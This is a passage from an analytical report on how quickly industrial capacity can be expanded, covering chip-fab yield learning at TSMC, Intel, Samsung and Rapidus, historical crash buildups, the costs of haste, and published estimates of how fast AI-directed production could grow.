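| 8 cm² AI chip, no repair | e^(−4) ≈ 2% | e^(−0.8) ≈ 45% |
| 8 cm² AI chip, faults in 6 cm² repairable | e^(−1) ≈ 37% | e^(−0.2) ≈ 82% |

A standard wafer holds about 65 chips of 8 cm². Only about one would work at the higher defect density, and about 29 at the lower one. Reducing the defect density could therefore give an AI chip fab almost 25 times as many good chips from the same machines, but a fab making 1 cm² chips would get only about 50% more.

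The last row shows why companies can sell large chips before the process is mature. Designers include spare sections so that faulty ones can be switched off. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 144 main processing units, but the standard version uses only 132. If engineers can work around any defect in three quarters of an 8 cm² chip, only defects in the other 2 cm² matter.

Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer chips than if they were spread evenly. Yields can also be lower because some chips with no defects are still too slow or use too much power to sell.

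### Finding the cause and waiting for proof

Engineers start by testing finished wafers and mapping the failures. If the bad chips form a ring near the edge, for example, an etching machine may be removing material unevenly. They check which machines the bad wafers went through, then slice open a failed chip and examine it under an electron microscope. Once they have a likely cause, they change a setting in the recipe, such as temperature or gas flow. They process some wafers with the old recipe and some with the new one, and compare the yields when both groups are finished.

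If diagnosis takes 20 days, the number of full cycles in a year depends mainly on how long the wafers take:

| Wafer time | Full cycle | Cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (typical at 2 nm) | 140 days | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 110 days | 3.3 |
| 50 days (Rapidus's target) | 70 days | 5.2 |
| 15 days (Rapidus's target for hot lots) | 35 days | 10.4 |

A fab improves faster than you might expect from two or three cycles a year, because engineers work on many defects at once. The number of cycles limits progress when one fault hides another, because engineers can't see the second until they have fixed the first.

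Engineers can also shorten the wait with partial test runs, called short loops. If a chip has 100 layers and each takes 1.2 days, a test of ten layers takes 12 days instead of 120. To test a change near the end of the process, they can use wafers that are already nine tenths finished. Short loops miss some problems, though, because later steps can damage earlier layers. If the fault is in the chip's design, the fab also needs a new mask, which took about nine and a half days to make for 10- and 7-nanometre chips.

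Producing more wafers makes rare faults easier to find. If each wafer holds 65 chips, a fault that ruins one chip in a thousand would appear about once in 20 wafers, but 65 times in 1,000. TSMC told customers in 2025 that high volume and a wide range of products were the main ways to reduce defects faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. But a fuller fab has longer queues, so each result takes longer to arrive.

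Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that reaching a commercial yield once took three to six months after a design was ready for production, and now takes about a year for advanced chips. The estimate for advanced chips is roughly consistent with the cycle times. If each full 140-day cycle halved the defect density, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 would take 2.3 cycles, or almost 11 months.

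Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months by processing wafers one at a time at every step. Other fabs process many wafers together at some steps, so they get fewer separate results to learn from. But some machines process fewer wafers an hour this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Ishimaru, a Rapidus engineer, acknowledges that raising yields quickly requires more data from the machines as well as a short cycle time.

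### What TSMC, Intel and Samsung have disclosed

Chipmakers rarely publish complete yield figures, and the best available are several years old. The two TSMC densities in the table come from *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020).

| Process | Date | Reported result | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm | 2019 | 0.09 defects per cm², three quarters after volume production began | Company |
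| TSMC 5 nm | August 2020 | 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm², early in volume production | Company chart |
| TSMC 2 nm | April 2025 | Fewer defects than three earlier processes at the same stage | Company chart without values |
| Intel 18A | November 2025 to May 2026 | Yield improving 7 to 8 percent a month | Company, starting level not given |
| Samsung 2 nm | 2026 | Yield in the mid-50s percent | Press report, chip size not given |

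TSMC's early 5-nanometre production had fewer defects than its 7-nanometre production at the same stage. Cutress suggests that EUV lithography helped, because each step can damage the wafer and one EUV step could replace four older ones. TSMC chose which defect curves to publish, but its customers buy the wafers and would notice if the figures were badly wrong.

By November 2025, yields on 18A, Intel's most advanced process in volume production, had been improving for seven or eight months, recently by about 7 percent a month, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. In May 2026 the chief executive was still giving 7 to 8 percent, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). These must be relative gains, because 7 percentage points a month would have added more than 90 points in 13 months,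 which is hardly possible. A relative gain of 7 percent a month would multiply the yield by about 2.4 over the same period (1.07¹³ ≈ 2.4), for example raising it from 27 percent to 65 percent.

In July, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) said the cost of the main version of its Panther Lake laptop chip had fallen by about half since January. Yield gains of 7 to 8 percent a month for six months would lower the cost of each good chip by 33 to 37 percent. Intel also credits higher volume and shorter cycle times, which could account for the rest of the drop.

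A broker inferred, in a note described in TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*, that the defect density of Intel's 18A process is already near the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes. That is hard to reconcile with Intel's forecast that 18A would not reach industry-standard yields until 2027, unless many chips fail for reasons other than defects, such as running too slowly.

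The Samsung figure, from New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium*, is even weaker evidence. A yield of 55 percent implies 0.6 defects per cm² if the chip measures 1 cm², but only 0.075 if it measures 8 cm². Samsung could therefore be far behind TSMC's earlier processes or slightly ahead of them, though its trouble winning customers makes a lead unlikely. In October, Liang (2026) wrote in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Samsung still had to prove it could achieve competitive yields at its Texas fab.

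### The same machines with different results

All these companies buy their EUV machines from ASML, so access to the machines can't explain the differences in their results. Northvolt similarly struggled with battery equipment that worked well for its Chinese competitors. But the chipmakers' processes also differ. Intel's 18A, for example, has its power wiring on the back of the wafer, while TSMC's first 2-nanometre process does not. A lower yield may therefore reflect a more ambitious design as well as less skill.

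Intel's account suggests that management was part of its problem. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that in early 2025 the company was trying to improve performance and yield at the same time. It then concentrated on stabilising performance before working on yield, according to TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026). That order makes sense because a change that makes transistors faster can introduce new defects, and engineers then can't tell whether their last repair worked.

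Zinsner also said that some people at Intel had resisted sharing data, and that progress improved once they shared it, according to a press report copied on the forum SemiWiki. Intel could have solved this problem earlier without any new equipment or science. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* reports that large differences between wafers were another problem. If some wafers turn out well and others badly in the same fab, the process can already produce good chips, and engineers have to find out what varied.

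### Copying a fab that works

Once one fab has a good yield, its owner can try to reproduce that yield elsewhere. Intel's method, called Copy Exactly, is to install the same models of machine, use the same settings and chemicals, and match details as small as the length of a pipe. Intel copies this closely because nobody knows which of the thousands of details affect yield. If a new fab differs in fifty ways and has a poor yield, each difference is a possible cause. But a local team can't freely improve its own recipe, because every change has to go to all the other fabs too.

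TSMC does much the same when it moves a process from Taiwan to Arizona: "everything is actually a copy from Taiwan", according to an executive quoted in Shilov (2024), *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program*. The Arizona fab is a test of how much of its learning a company can transfer. The fab began making trial wafers in April 2024, using a 4-nanometre process that TSMC had developed from the 5-nanometre one it had run in Tainan since 2020.

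That October, the president of TSMC's American business said that the Arizona yield was 4 percent higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. Six months is only long enough for about two generations of wafers, so the Arizona engineers can't have repeated four years of learning in that time. Nearly all of the yield must have come from the copied process and the people who brought it.

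TSMC's claim that its Arizona fab had a higher yield than its Taiwan fabs has limits, because the company made it before volume production, when the fab was making few wafers and engineers could watch each one closely. *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* (Wang and Kuo) reports that in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive said only that key metrics in Arizona were approaching Taiwan's level. He may have meant costs and cycle times as well as yield. Even if Arizona's yield was slightly below Taiwan's, the fab skipped most of the usual yield ramp.

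Copying did not speed up installing the machines, which took longer in Arizona than in Tainan. TSMC also sent technicians from Taiwan who knew things that weren't in the written recipes, so another company with only the recipes might have done worse.

Rapidus, for example, had no working factory to copy. It based its process on IBM's and trained more than 150 engineers at Albany, New York, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). But IBM had developed the process for research and had never used it for mass production.

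Rapidus had working transistors within weeks of starting its first lot, but 16 months later it reportedly still had no working SRAM, the fast memory built into almost every processor. An SRAM cell usually needs six closely matched transistors, and an advanced processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. Rapidus had planned to have working cells by summer 2026 so that it could start mass production by March 2028, according to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) ("Japan's 2-nanometre chips are in doubt!"), a Chinese article that cites Bloomberg. Rapidus is now at least several months behind schedule.

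The comparison suggests that buying a process before anyone has worked out how to mass-produce it saves much less time than copying one that already works. But it doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because TSMC also has decades more experience than Rapidus.

### What machine learning has added

A fab's machines record far more data than engineers can read, so improving yield seems well suited to machine learning. Software can compare thousands of sensor readings with later test results and suggest which machine or setting caused a fault. TSMC lists machine-learning control among its methods for raising yields across its fabs, and Rapidus plans to use AI to adjust its designs and manufacturing together, but neither company gives a measured gain.

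Nobody outside Intel can tell how much AI contributed to its monthly improvements. The company says it is taking an "AI-first" approach to its operations, but over the same period it was also stabilising its process, sharing more data and making more wafers. Isolating the AI's effect would require comparing similar fabs or production lines with and without the software.

In 2023, researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research directly compared engineers with algorithms in a simulation, where they competed to find a good etching recipe at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, when there was little data, and the algorithms did better at the final adjustments. Using an expert first and then an algorithm cut the cost by about half compared with using the expert alone. A simulated test gives its result immediately, but a real fab has to process wafers first.

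The time such software could save therefore depends on which part of the work it improves. Suppose solving a problem takes five cycles of 140 days, or 700 days in total. Instant diagnosis would save 20 days per cycle, reducing the total to 600 days. If better experiments let engineers solve the problem in three cycles, the total would fall to 420 days, even if diagnosis were no faster.

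## Which steps resisted compression across the cases?

Better software might help a chip factory's engineers choose better experiments, but they would still have to wait months for each batch of wafers. In most of the other buildups, builders likewise made part of the work much faster, and then a different step limited the overall speed.

The table compares the best time in each case with the nearest slower one. Both times start from similar events where the records allow, but the "ordinary time" is often from a single slower project rather than an average.

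| Case | Ordinary time | Best time | What builders sped up | What then set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants | 15 months to build an industrial plant | 7 months to the first tank | Construction | Tools, drawings and trained workers |
| Liberty ships | 244 days (first ship) | 21 days; 7½ for the *Peary* | Hull assembly and fitting-out | Steel plate and engines |
| Soviet tank plants | About 2 years for a new factory | 6 months to regain old output | Restarting in existing halls | Making parts with few experienced workers |
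| Uranium for one bomb | No precedent | 29 months from groundbreaking | Design and construction | Getting the plants to work well |
| Synthetic rubber plants | 18 months (official estimate) | 7 months (part of one plant) | Construction | Butadiene, then tyre makers' mills |
| mRNA vaccines | Several years | 11 months | Vaccine design and factory preparation | Trials, then lipids and filling lines |
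| US machine tools | 12 months' backlog (1940) | 9 months' backlog (1942) | Toolmakers' output | Demand, which grew almost as fast |
| Huoshenshan hospital | Years for a permanent hospital | 10 days | Approval, design and assembly | Fitting ventilation and medical equipment |
| Beijing–Shanghai railway | No close match | 38 months | Land, approvals and viaducts | The slowest section, then testing |
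| Tesla's Shanghai building | At least 17 months | 6 months | Approval and construction | The ramp |
| Battery plants | Over 5 years to approach rated output | No reliable record | Construction | Scrap and slow test results |
| Leading-edge chip fabs | 43 months (Arizona) | 27 months (Tainan) | Construction and installation | Installing and adjusting machines |
| Yield on a new chip line | About a year | About 6 months (Arizona) | Learning, by copying | Wafers' cycle time |
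| AI data centres | 1 to 2 years | 122 days | The building, by reusing a factory | Grid power |

The time saved varied widely. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship by a factor of nearly 12, but the Tainan fab still took almost two thirds as long as the Arizona one, and two years of rapid expansion shortened the toolmakers' backlog by only a quarter. Huoshenshan was built in ten days, but that exaggerates the effect of haste, because a temporary hospital needs much less work than a permanent one.

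Even a huge gain on some steps has a limited effect on the whole project. If the steps have to follow one another, and builders can do some of them *k* times as fast:

total time = time for the fixed steps + time for the other steps / *k*

Suppose a project takes 24 months, 6 of which cannot be shortened. Doing the rest three times as fast cuts the total to 12 months. Doing it ten times as fast cuts the total to 7.8 months, and speeding it up further can't bring the total below 6. To go lower, builders have to overlap the steps or shorten the fixed ones.

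### How each kind of step responded

The time spent on permits and design fell greatly when the people in charge wanted it to. Wuhan's planners adapted an old hospital design in 24 hours, and Taiwanese fabs need 6 months for permits and design, while American ones need 14. Extra shifts also saved time, but a week has a fixed number of hours, so larger savings had to come from bigger crews or a different way of working.

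On-site assembly shrank even more, although some of the work had only moved elsewhere. Broad, for example, did most of the work on its 57-storey tower in its factory. Moving work off site saves time when workshops can make many sections at once or start before the foundations are ready.

Staffing was quick when managers could split a trade into narrow jobs, as the shipyards did with welding. Toolmakers and the technicians who install chip machines took much longer to train, and companies in a hurry usually borrowed them from another site.

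Specialised equipment was different because the builder did not control its manufacture. A single buyer could sometimes jump the queue, but buyers as a group got their machines sooner only after the manufacturers and their suppliers had expanded.

Companies took much less time to learn to run a process when they could copy one that already worked and bring in people who had run it. TSMC did this in Arizona, while Rapidus had no working factory to copy and fell behind schedule.

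Builders could not shorten curing, cooling or ageing by spending more money. These steps went faster only when somebody changed the method, as with steam curing, drains in soft ground and hollow forgings. Collecting enough uranium for a bomb also went faster once the plants at Oak Ridge began working in sequence.

### Steps that are hard to classify

Tunnelling takes place on site, but extra workers do little to speed it up because only a few fit at the rock face. How much a step can be shortened therefore depends on how many people can work on it at once, and whether it takes place on site is only a rough guide to that.

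The time needed to accumulate material was also only partly a physical limit. A second uranium plant, if it worked, would have doubled the rate of collection using the same method. More spending could therefore have shortened this step, but only after engineers had learned to run the first plant.

The vaccine trials combined several kinds of delay. More money could have paid for more volunteers, which would have brought results sooner, but it could not have shortened the gap between doses, and regulators decided how long the safety follow-up lasted.

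The slow first charge of a battery seemed to have a physical minimum time until researchers shortened it in the laboratory. Other steps that now seem to have such a minimum may also be shortened. At Los Alamos, by contrast, scientists could not learn that the planned bomb would fail until they had plutonium from a working reactor.

A step that is easy to shorten can still cause a long delay if nobody tries, as workers' housing did at Willow Run. The evidence on which steps resisted compression also comes mostly from completed projects, so permits and finance may be greater obstacles than these cases suggest.

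### What haste costs

Builders who can go faster still have to decide whether it is worth the money. Business researchers call the penalty for rushing a "time compression diseconomy". Dierickx and Cool (1989) introduced the idea in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* to explain why a rich company can't quickly copy a rival's reputation or expertise. In their example, an American who wants a lawn as fine as a British lord's is happy to pay for good soil, seed and daily watering, but the lawn also takes five centuries of upkeep.

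Dierickx and Cool's more practical example is research. Spending at a given rate for two years produces more knowledge than spending at twice that rate for one year, although the total cost is the same. They see this as an ordinary case of diminishing returns, in which time stays fixed while the other inputs increase.

Suppose the knowledge gained in a year equals that year's spending raised to the power 0.8. Spending 1 unit a year for two years produces 2 units of knowledge. Spending 2 units in a single year produces about 1.74 units (2^0.8), or 13 percent less. Gaining 2 units of knowledge in one year would require spending about 2.38 units, 19 percent more than the two-year total.

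The size of the penalty depends on the work, and according to a footnote in the 1989 paper, many processes have no penalty. A later entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* links its size to a process's productivity, its cycle time and how quickly an organisation can absorb new resources. The toolmaker Warner & Swasey had trouble absorbing recruits in 1950, when it hired more than its production workers could easily teach.

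By contrast, *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated that ordinary projects would often have cost less if companies had finished them sooner. The study covered 459 oil and gas investments made worldwide between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a month earlier would have saved an estimated $6.3 million. Only 12 percent of the projects were at a point where more speed would have cost more.

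Both findings make sense if a project has two kinds of cost. Rent, supervision and interest grow with every month it lasts, while overtime, crowding and mistakes grow as the schedule gets tighter. A simple version is:

cost = *aT* + *b* / *T*

Here *T* is the duration in months, *a* is the monthly running cost and *b* sets how expensive it is to hurry. With *a* at $2 million and *b* at 800, the cost in millions of dollars is:

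| Duration | Running cost | Cost of hurrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 months | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 months | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 months | 10 | 160 | 170 |

Cutting a schedule from 40 months to 20 saves money, but cutting it from 10 to 5 is very expensive. Most of the oil and gas projects seem to have taken longer than the cheapest duration, and most emergency projects seem to have taken less. The Pentagon, built around the clock, cost 1.8 times its budget.

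It is odd that so many oil companies would choose to be both slow and expensive. In Fernandes and Rigato's model, owners hurry as long as an earlier finish is worth more than it costs, so none would pass up such a saving. The companies may have managed their projects badly, or lacked the people and permits to go faster. Well-run projects may also tend to be both quick and cheap, in which case part of the estimated saving comes from good management, not speed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that acceleration was more efficient with experienced managers, in larger firms and in politically stable countries, which fits all three explanations.

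### How much of the delay was avoidable?

Poor decisions and coordination delayed some of the buildups by many months. For example, the American government cancelled its first rubber programme, and the Manhattan Project treated its uranium plants as competing alternatives. Physical processes explain little of the longest industrial waits, because an order for a large forging or transformer spends most of its time in a queue.

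A long queue does not necessarily mean that planning failed, though. Even a perfect planner would have had too few machine tools in 1941, because the toolmakers had not yet made enough. Someone who foresaw the war in 1938 could have ordered them in time, but that would have taken political foresight as well as skill at planning factories. Hindsight also makes some choices look worse than they were. For example, nobody in 1942 knew how well each method of enriching uranium would work.

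The cases can't support a single percentage for avoidable delay. Their figures measure different things, and for each case, any estimate of what would have happened under better management is a guess.

### Productivity gaps between similar plants

Economists look for bad management more systematically by comparing plants that make similar products. They usually measure labour productivity or total factor productivity, which also counts inputs other than labour. If some plants produce far more from the same inputs, the others may be able to learn from them.

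Productivity varies widely among plants in the same industry. The economist Chad Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, found even wider differences in government data on manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2016. The plant at the 75th percentile had almost twice the total factor productivity of the one at the 25th, and more than twice the output per hour worked. The gaps grew over those years, and the two studies also measured inputs differently.

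Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, tested how much of this comes from management. With the US Census Bureau, they surveyed about 35,000 factories in each of two years, 2010 and 2015. The law required factories to respond. Sixteen questions asked how the plant monitored production, set targets and rewarded or promoted people, and the answers produced a score from 0 to 1. They then calculated:

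share explained = (productivity change per point of score × 90–10 gap in scores) / 90–10 gap in productivity

Management accounted for about 22 percent of the gap in labour productivity between firms. Research spending accounted for roughly the same share, workers' education for 16 percent and computer spending for 12 percent. Because these factors overlap, all four together accounted for only 44 percent. For total factor productivity, management accounted for 18 percent of the gap and all four factors for 32.5 percent.

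If the four factors explained the same share of the gap that Syverson found, raising a plant from the 10th percentile to the 90th on all four would increase its output by about 24 percent (1.92^0.325 ≈ 1.24). That gain would be useful, but far smaller than those shipyards made on Liberty ships.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the survey does not prove that management causes the gap. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were 26 percent more productive per worker, but the difference drops to about 4 percent after controlling for equipment, materials, size, education and industry. When a plant raised its score by that much between 2010 and 2015, its productivity rose by only about 1.4 percent. This figure is probably too low, because about half the variation in scores is noise. At some 500 plants, two managers answered the survey separately, and their answers often differed.

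Bloom and colleagues cite the Liberty shipyards as one example of similar sites that performed unequally. Management doesn't explain all of the difference there either, since the more productive yards had bigger cranes and more floor space.

### What happened when managers got help

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes one that ran from 2008 to 2010 in 28 plants belonging to 17 Indian cotton-weaving firms. Researchers working with a consulting company gave free advice to plants chosen at random and compared them with the others. *Does Management Matter?* reports that productivity rose 17 percent in the first year. Output rose 9.4 percent and quality defects fell by roughly half, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The firms seem not to have made the recommended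 changes earlier mainly because they did not know about them or did not believe they would pay.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years later and found that those given the advice had dropped about half of the new practices, often after a manager left. These plants still used more good practices than the others, but few practices had spread from one firm to another.

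The American government ran a much larger programme, Training Within Industry, during the Second World War. Its three courses taught supervisors at war contractors how to instruct new workers, handle people and disputes, and improve working methods. The government planned to teach all three to all 11,575 firms that applied, but it had too few instructors. Only 7 percent of the firms received all three courses, and 48 percent received none.

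In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) used this shortage to compare trained and untrained applicant firms from before the war until ten years after the training. Training raised sales by 5.3 percent and productivity by 6 percent within a year, and the productivity gain grew to 27 percent after ten years. The trained firms' suppliers and customers also improved.

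Instructors trained firms in the order they applied, so keener managers may have been more likely to get a place. But the trained and untrained firms had similar characteristics and were growing at similar rates before the training, so this is a smaller concern. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment with the same title, reproduced the main results and found that they held under other statistical methods. They used the same data, so their check would not reveal errors in the original records.

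The first-year effect matters most for a wartime buildup, because the war ended before most firms saw the larger gains. Six percent is small compared with the increase in American munitions plants as a whole, where output per worker nearly tripled between September 1941 and September 1942.

### Why these gaps are a weak guide to a better planner

These studies compare existing managers, so they can estimate what would happen if a weak manager became as good as a strong one, but not what someone much better than the strongest would achieve. A plant that does everything on the Census Bureau's list scores 1, and the survey can't record a better idea that isn't on the list. Wartime instructors likewise taught methods that good factories already used. If every manager in the sample believes that a battery needs a slow first charge, comparing them can't show that a faster one would work.

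Plants in the same industry also face much the same suppliers, permits and known processes, so comparing them doesn't show what could be gained by changing those conditions, such as by persuading turbine makers to expand two years before the orders arrive. For both reasons, the gaps between plants may greatly understate what a better planner could do.

They may also overstate it. Most of the studies measure output by its value, so a plant that can charge higher prices looks more productive even if it makes no more goods. Some plants have a better location or newer machines. Cunningham and colleagues list other causes that a manager might not be able to change, including regulation and the cost of adjusting equipment and staff.

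The largest problem is that productivity and speed are different. A factory can become 27 percent more productive and still wait 23 months for a lathe. The owner of the motor factory described at the start could begin production four months sooner after groundbreaking by ordering the press earlier, without any worker or machine becoming more productive.

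## How fast do researchers think production directed by advanced AI could grow?

Several researchers have used wartime records and productivity gaps like these to estimate how fast advanced AI could expand industry. Many expect the number of robots and factories to double about once a year, and a few think each doubling could eventually take only weeks. The estimates differ mainly in whether they assume people or machines do the planning and the physical work.

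### Growth rates taken from wartime

Denain and Rivière make the most cautious assumption. In their forecast, robots suddenly become very useful, but ordinary human engineers and managers still run the factories. They compared how fast output grew before and after shocks such as the Second World War and the invasion of Ukraine. For example, American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiplier was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after the shock.

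They then apply this factor to robots. Production of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, doubles about every 42 months, or grows 1.22-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.71-fold growth a year, which would double production about every 16 months.

For humanoid robots, the wartime multipliers give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030 if the shock comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière's count of factories and parts gives a lower figure. A new factory takes at best 6 to 9 months to build in China, so companies would spend much of 2028 building. The scarcest part is the reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 robots a year, even if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to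 10 million humanoids a year plausible if makers expand aggressively. The parts count is the better guide because the wartime multipliers depend heavily on how little each industry made before the shock.

In AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025, AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by December 2027. The scenario uses the wartime conversion of car factories as a guide and supposes that a similar conversion could happen several times faster with superintelligent planning. Better planning could have prevented the housing shortage at Willow Run, but Ford would still have needed machine tools to cut 30,000 dies.

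The scenario's account of software research is also a reason for caution. By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher each think roughly 50 times as fast as a person, but together they speed up the discovery of better algorithms only about 50-fold. They spend much of their time waiting for computers to run experiments, and experiments in a factory usually take longer.

### Directing workers, then replacing them

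Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. For example, a worker might carry a phone whose camera lets the AI watch and give advice. The note estimates that physical output could increase tenfold. It multiplies gains of about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from moving office workers into manual jobs, then rounds the product from 12 to 10.

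That estimate is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Management also explains only part of the gap between firms, and consultants' advice raised productivity in the Indian weaving mills by only 17 percent in the first year. An AI might give much better advice, but twice as many manual workers would still need more machines, and ten times the output would need far more steel and power.

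Forethought then estimates how quickly robots could double in number once they do all the work, using two methods:

- The value that American manufacturing adds in a year is about half the value of its physical capital. If it made only more factories and machines, it could double them in about two years. Better control by AI might make this two to four times faster.
- A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories for robots, instead of renting space in old ones, lengthens this to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering brings it back to about one.

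Both methods suggest a doubling time of about a year. But a factory that doubles its output needs twice as much steel, power and machinery, so its suppliers have to grow too.

### An economy that copies its own equipment

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he summarises in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, including by controlling robots. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, with data on those industries' buildings and machines. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

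Suppose one machine makes 10 tons of steel a year and another turns that steel into two new machines. Two machines make two more a year, so the growth rate is 1 per year. If they also need a third machine to supply power, three machines make two more a year, and the rate falls to 0.67. The full calculation covers all the industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest.

A growth rate of 1 per year means doubling in about eight months, not twelve, because each new machine starts making others at once:

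doubling time = 0.693 / growth rate

The table gives Binder's results as he adds more realistic assumptions. In the middle column, plants run day and night but stop for maintenance, and in the last column they never stop. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

| Assumption added | Rate per year, with stops (doubling time) | Rate per year, no stops (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
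| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

These rates assume no new technology beyond the AI and robots. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because it consumes about four fifths of its output and would have no workers for extra factories. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent.

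The results are more sensitive to costs than Binder's article suggests. The article says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the series, however, if robots are ten times as expensive and AI needs ten times as much computing, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18.

Energy could slow growth by a similar amount. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal or gas to replace it would greatly damage the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030, would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.45. He agreed with a commenter who objected that four hours was not nearly enough. One doubling a year is therefore optimistic for an economy that uses today's methods without fossil fuels.

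### What a delay costs

Waiting is expensive in an economy that grows this fast, because equipment in an unfinished factory can't make more equipment. Suppose each unit of equipment makes *r* new units a year, and each new unit takes *τ* years to enter service. The equipment that enters service now is what factories produced *τ* years ago, when the stock *K* was smaller:

growth of *K* now = *r* × (*K* at time *t* − *τ*)

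If the stock grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gτ*) at that time. Dividing both sides by the present stock gives:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

Because *g* is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With *r* = 1 and *τ* = 0.5, guessing *g* = 0.70 gives e^(−0.35) ≈ 0.70, which matches the guess.

| Average delay *τ* | *g* when *r* = 1 (doubling time) | *g* when *r* = 2 (doubling time) |
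|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (8 months) | 2.00 (4 months) |
| 0.5 years | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.13 (7 months) |
| 2 years | 0.43 (20 months) | 0.60 (14 months) |

Doubling the productivity of equipment doubles the growth rate if there is no construction delay, but raises it by only about 40 percent if construction takes two years. Shortening construction times brings a larger gain as equipment becomes more productive.

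The delay *τ* is the average time that materials sit idle before they are used in production, which can be shorter than the construction time. If builders add materials steadily over six months, the average piece sits idle for three months. But this assumes that the plant reaches rated output on the day it opens. If a battery plant takes five years to reach rated output, some of its equipment is underused for much longer.

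The series uses the mistaken figure of 168 days for building Tesla's Shanghai plant, but this hardly affects the result. If equipment takes about five weeks to enter service, raising the average delay for buildings from three months to six lowers the growth rate only from 0.70 to 0.66.

In a later, more detailed version, Binder gives each industry its own delay. He assumes that AI eliminates time spent on permits and that robot crews match the fastest physical times anyone has demonstrated. He keeps these physical floors:

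- Concrete has to harden, which takes two weeks for precast pieces.
- The heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to cure.
- Chemical plants have to condition their catalysts.
- Chip factories need time to raise their yields.
- Crops, trees and cell cultures have to grow. Drugs made in cell cultures need 30 to 60 days.

He leaves out time spent in queues, such as the years buyers now wait for a transformer. That is reasonable once every supplier is growing at the same rate, but not in the first few years.

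Achieving some of the shorter times would also be expensive. The model cuts most production times to a third, so a wafer would pass through a chip factory in 30 days instead of 90. That is about how long it would take if it never waited for a machine. To avoid those waits, owners would have to buy more machines and leave many of them idle for part of the day.

### The first doubling

No economy could grow at the maximum rate immediately, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder modelled the shift towards making machines with 71 broader industry groups and found that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because all production needs it.

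The four years include construction delays averaging roughly four to six months. Without delays, the first doubling of energy output would take 2.4 years. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because the country now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would need. People's consumption stays at its present level at first. Dismantling offices and shops to reuse their parts would save at most a few months, because most existing buildings are in use or are homes.

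The four-year figure is more useful than the one-year figure for judging what would happen soon after AGI arrived, but it is still optimistic. It assumes that every job can be automated from the first day and that a single planner directs all investment. The 71 groups are also too broad to show a shortage of one specialised part, such as the mirrors that only Zeiss makes for ASML.

### Production designed for robots

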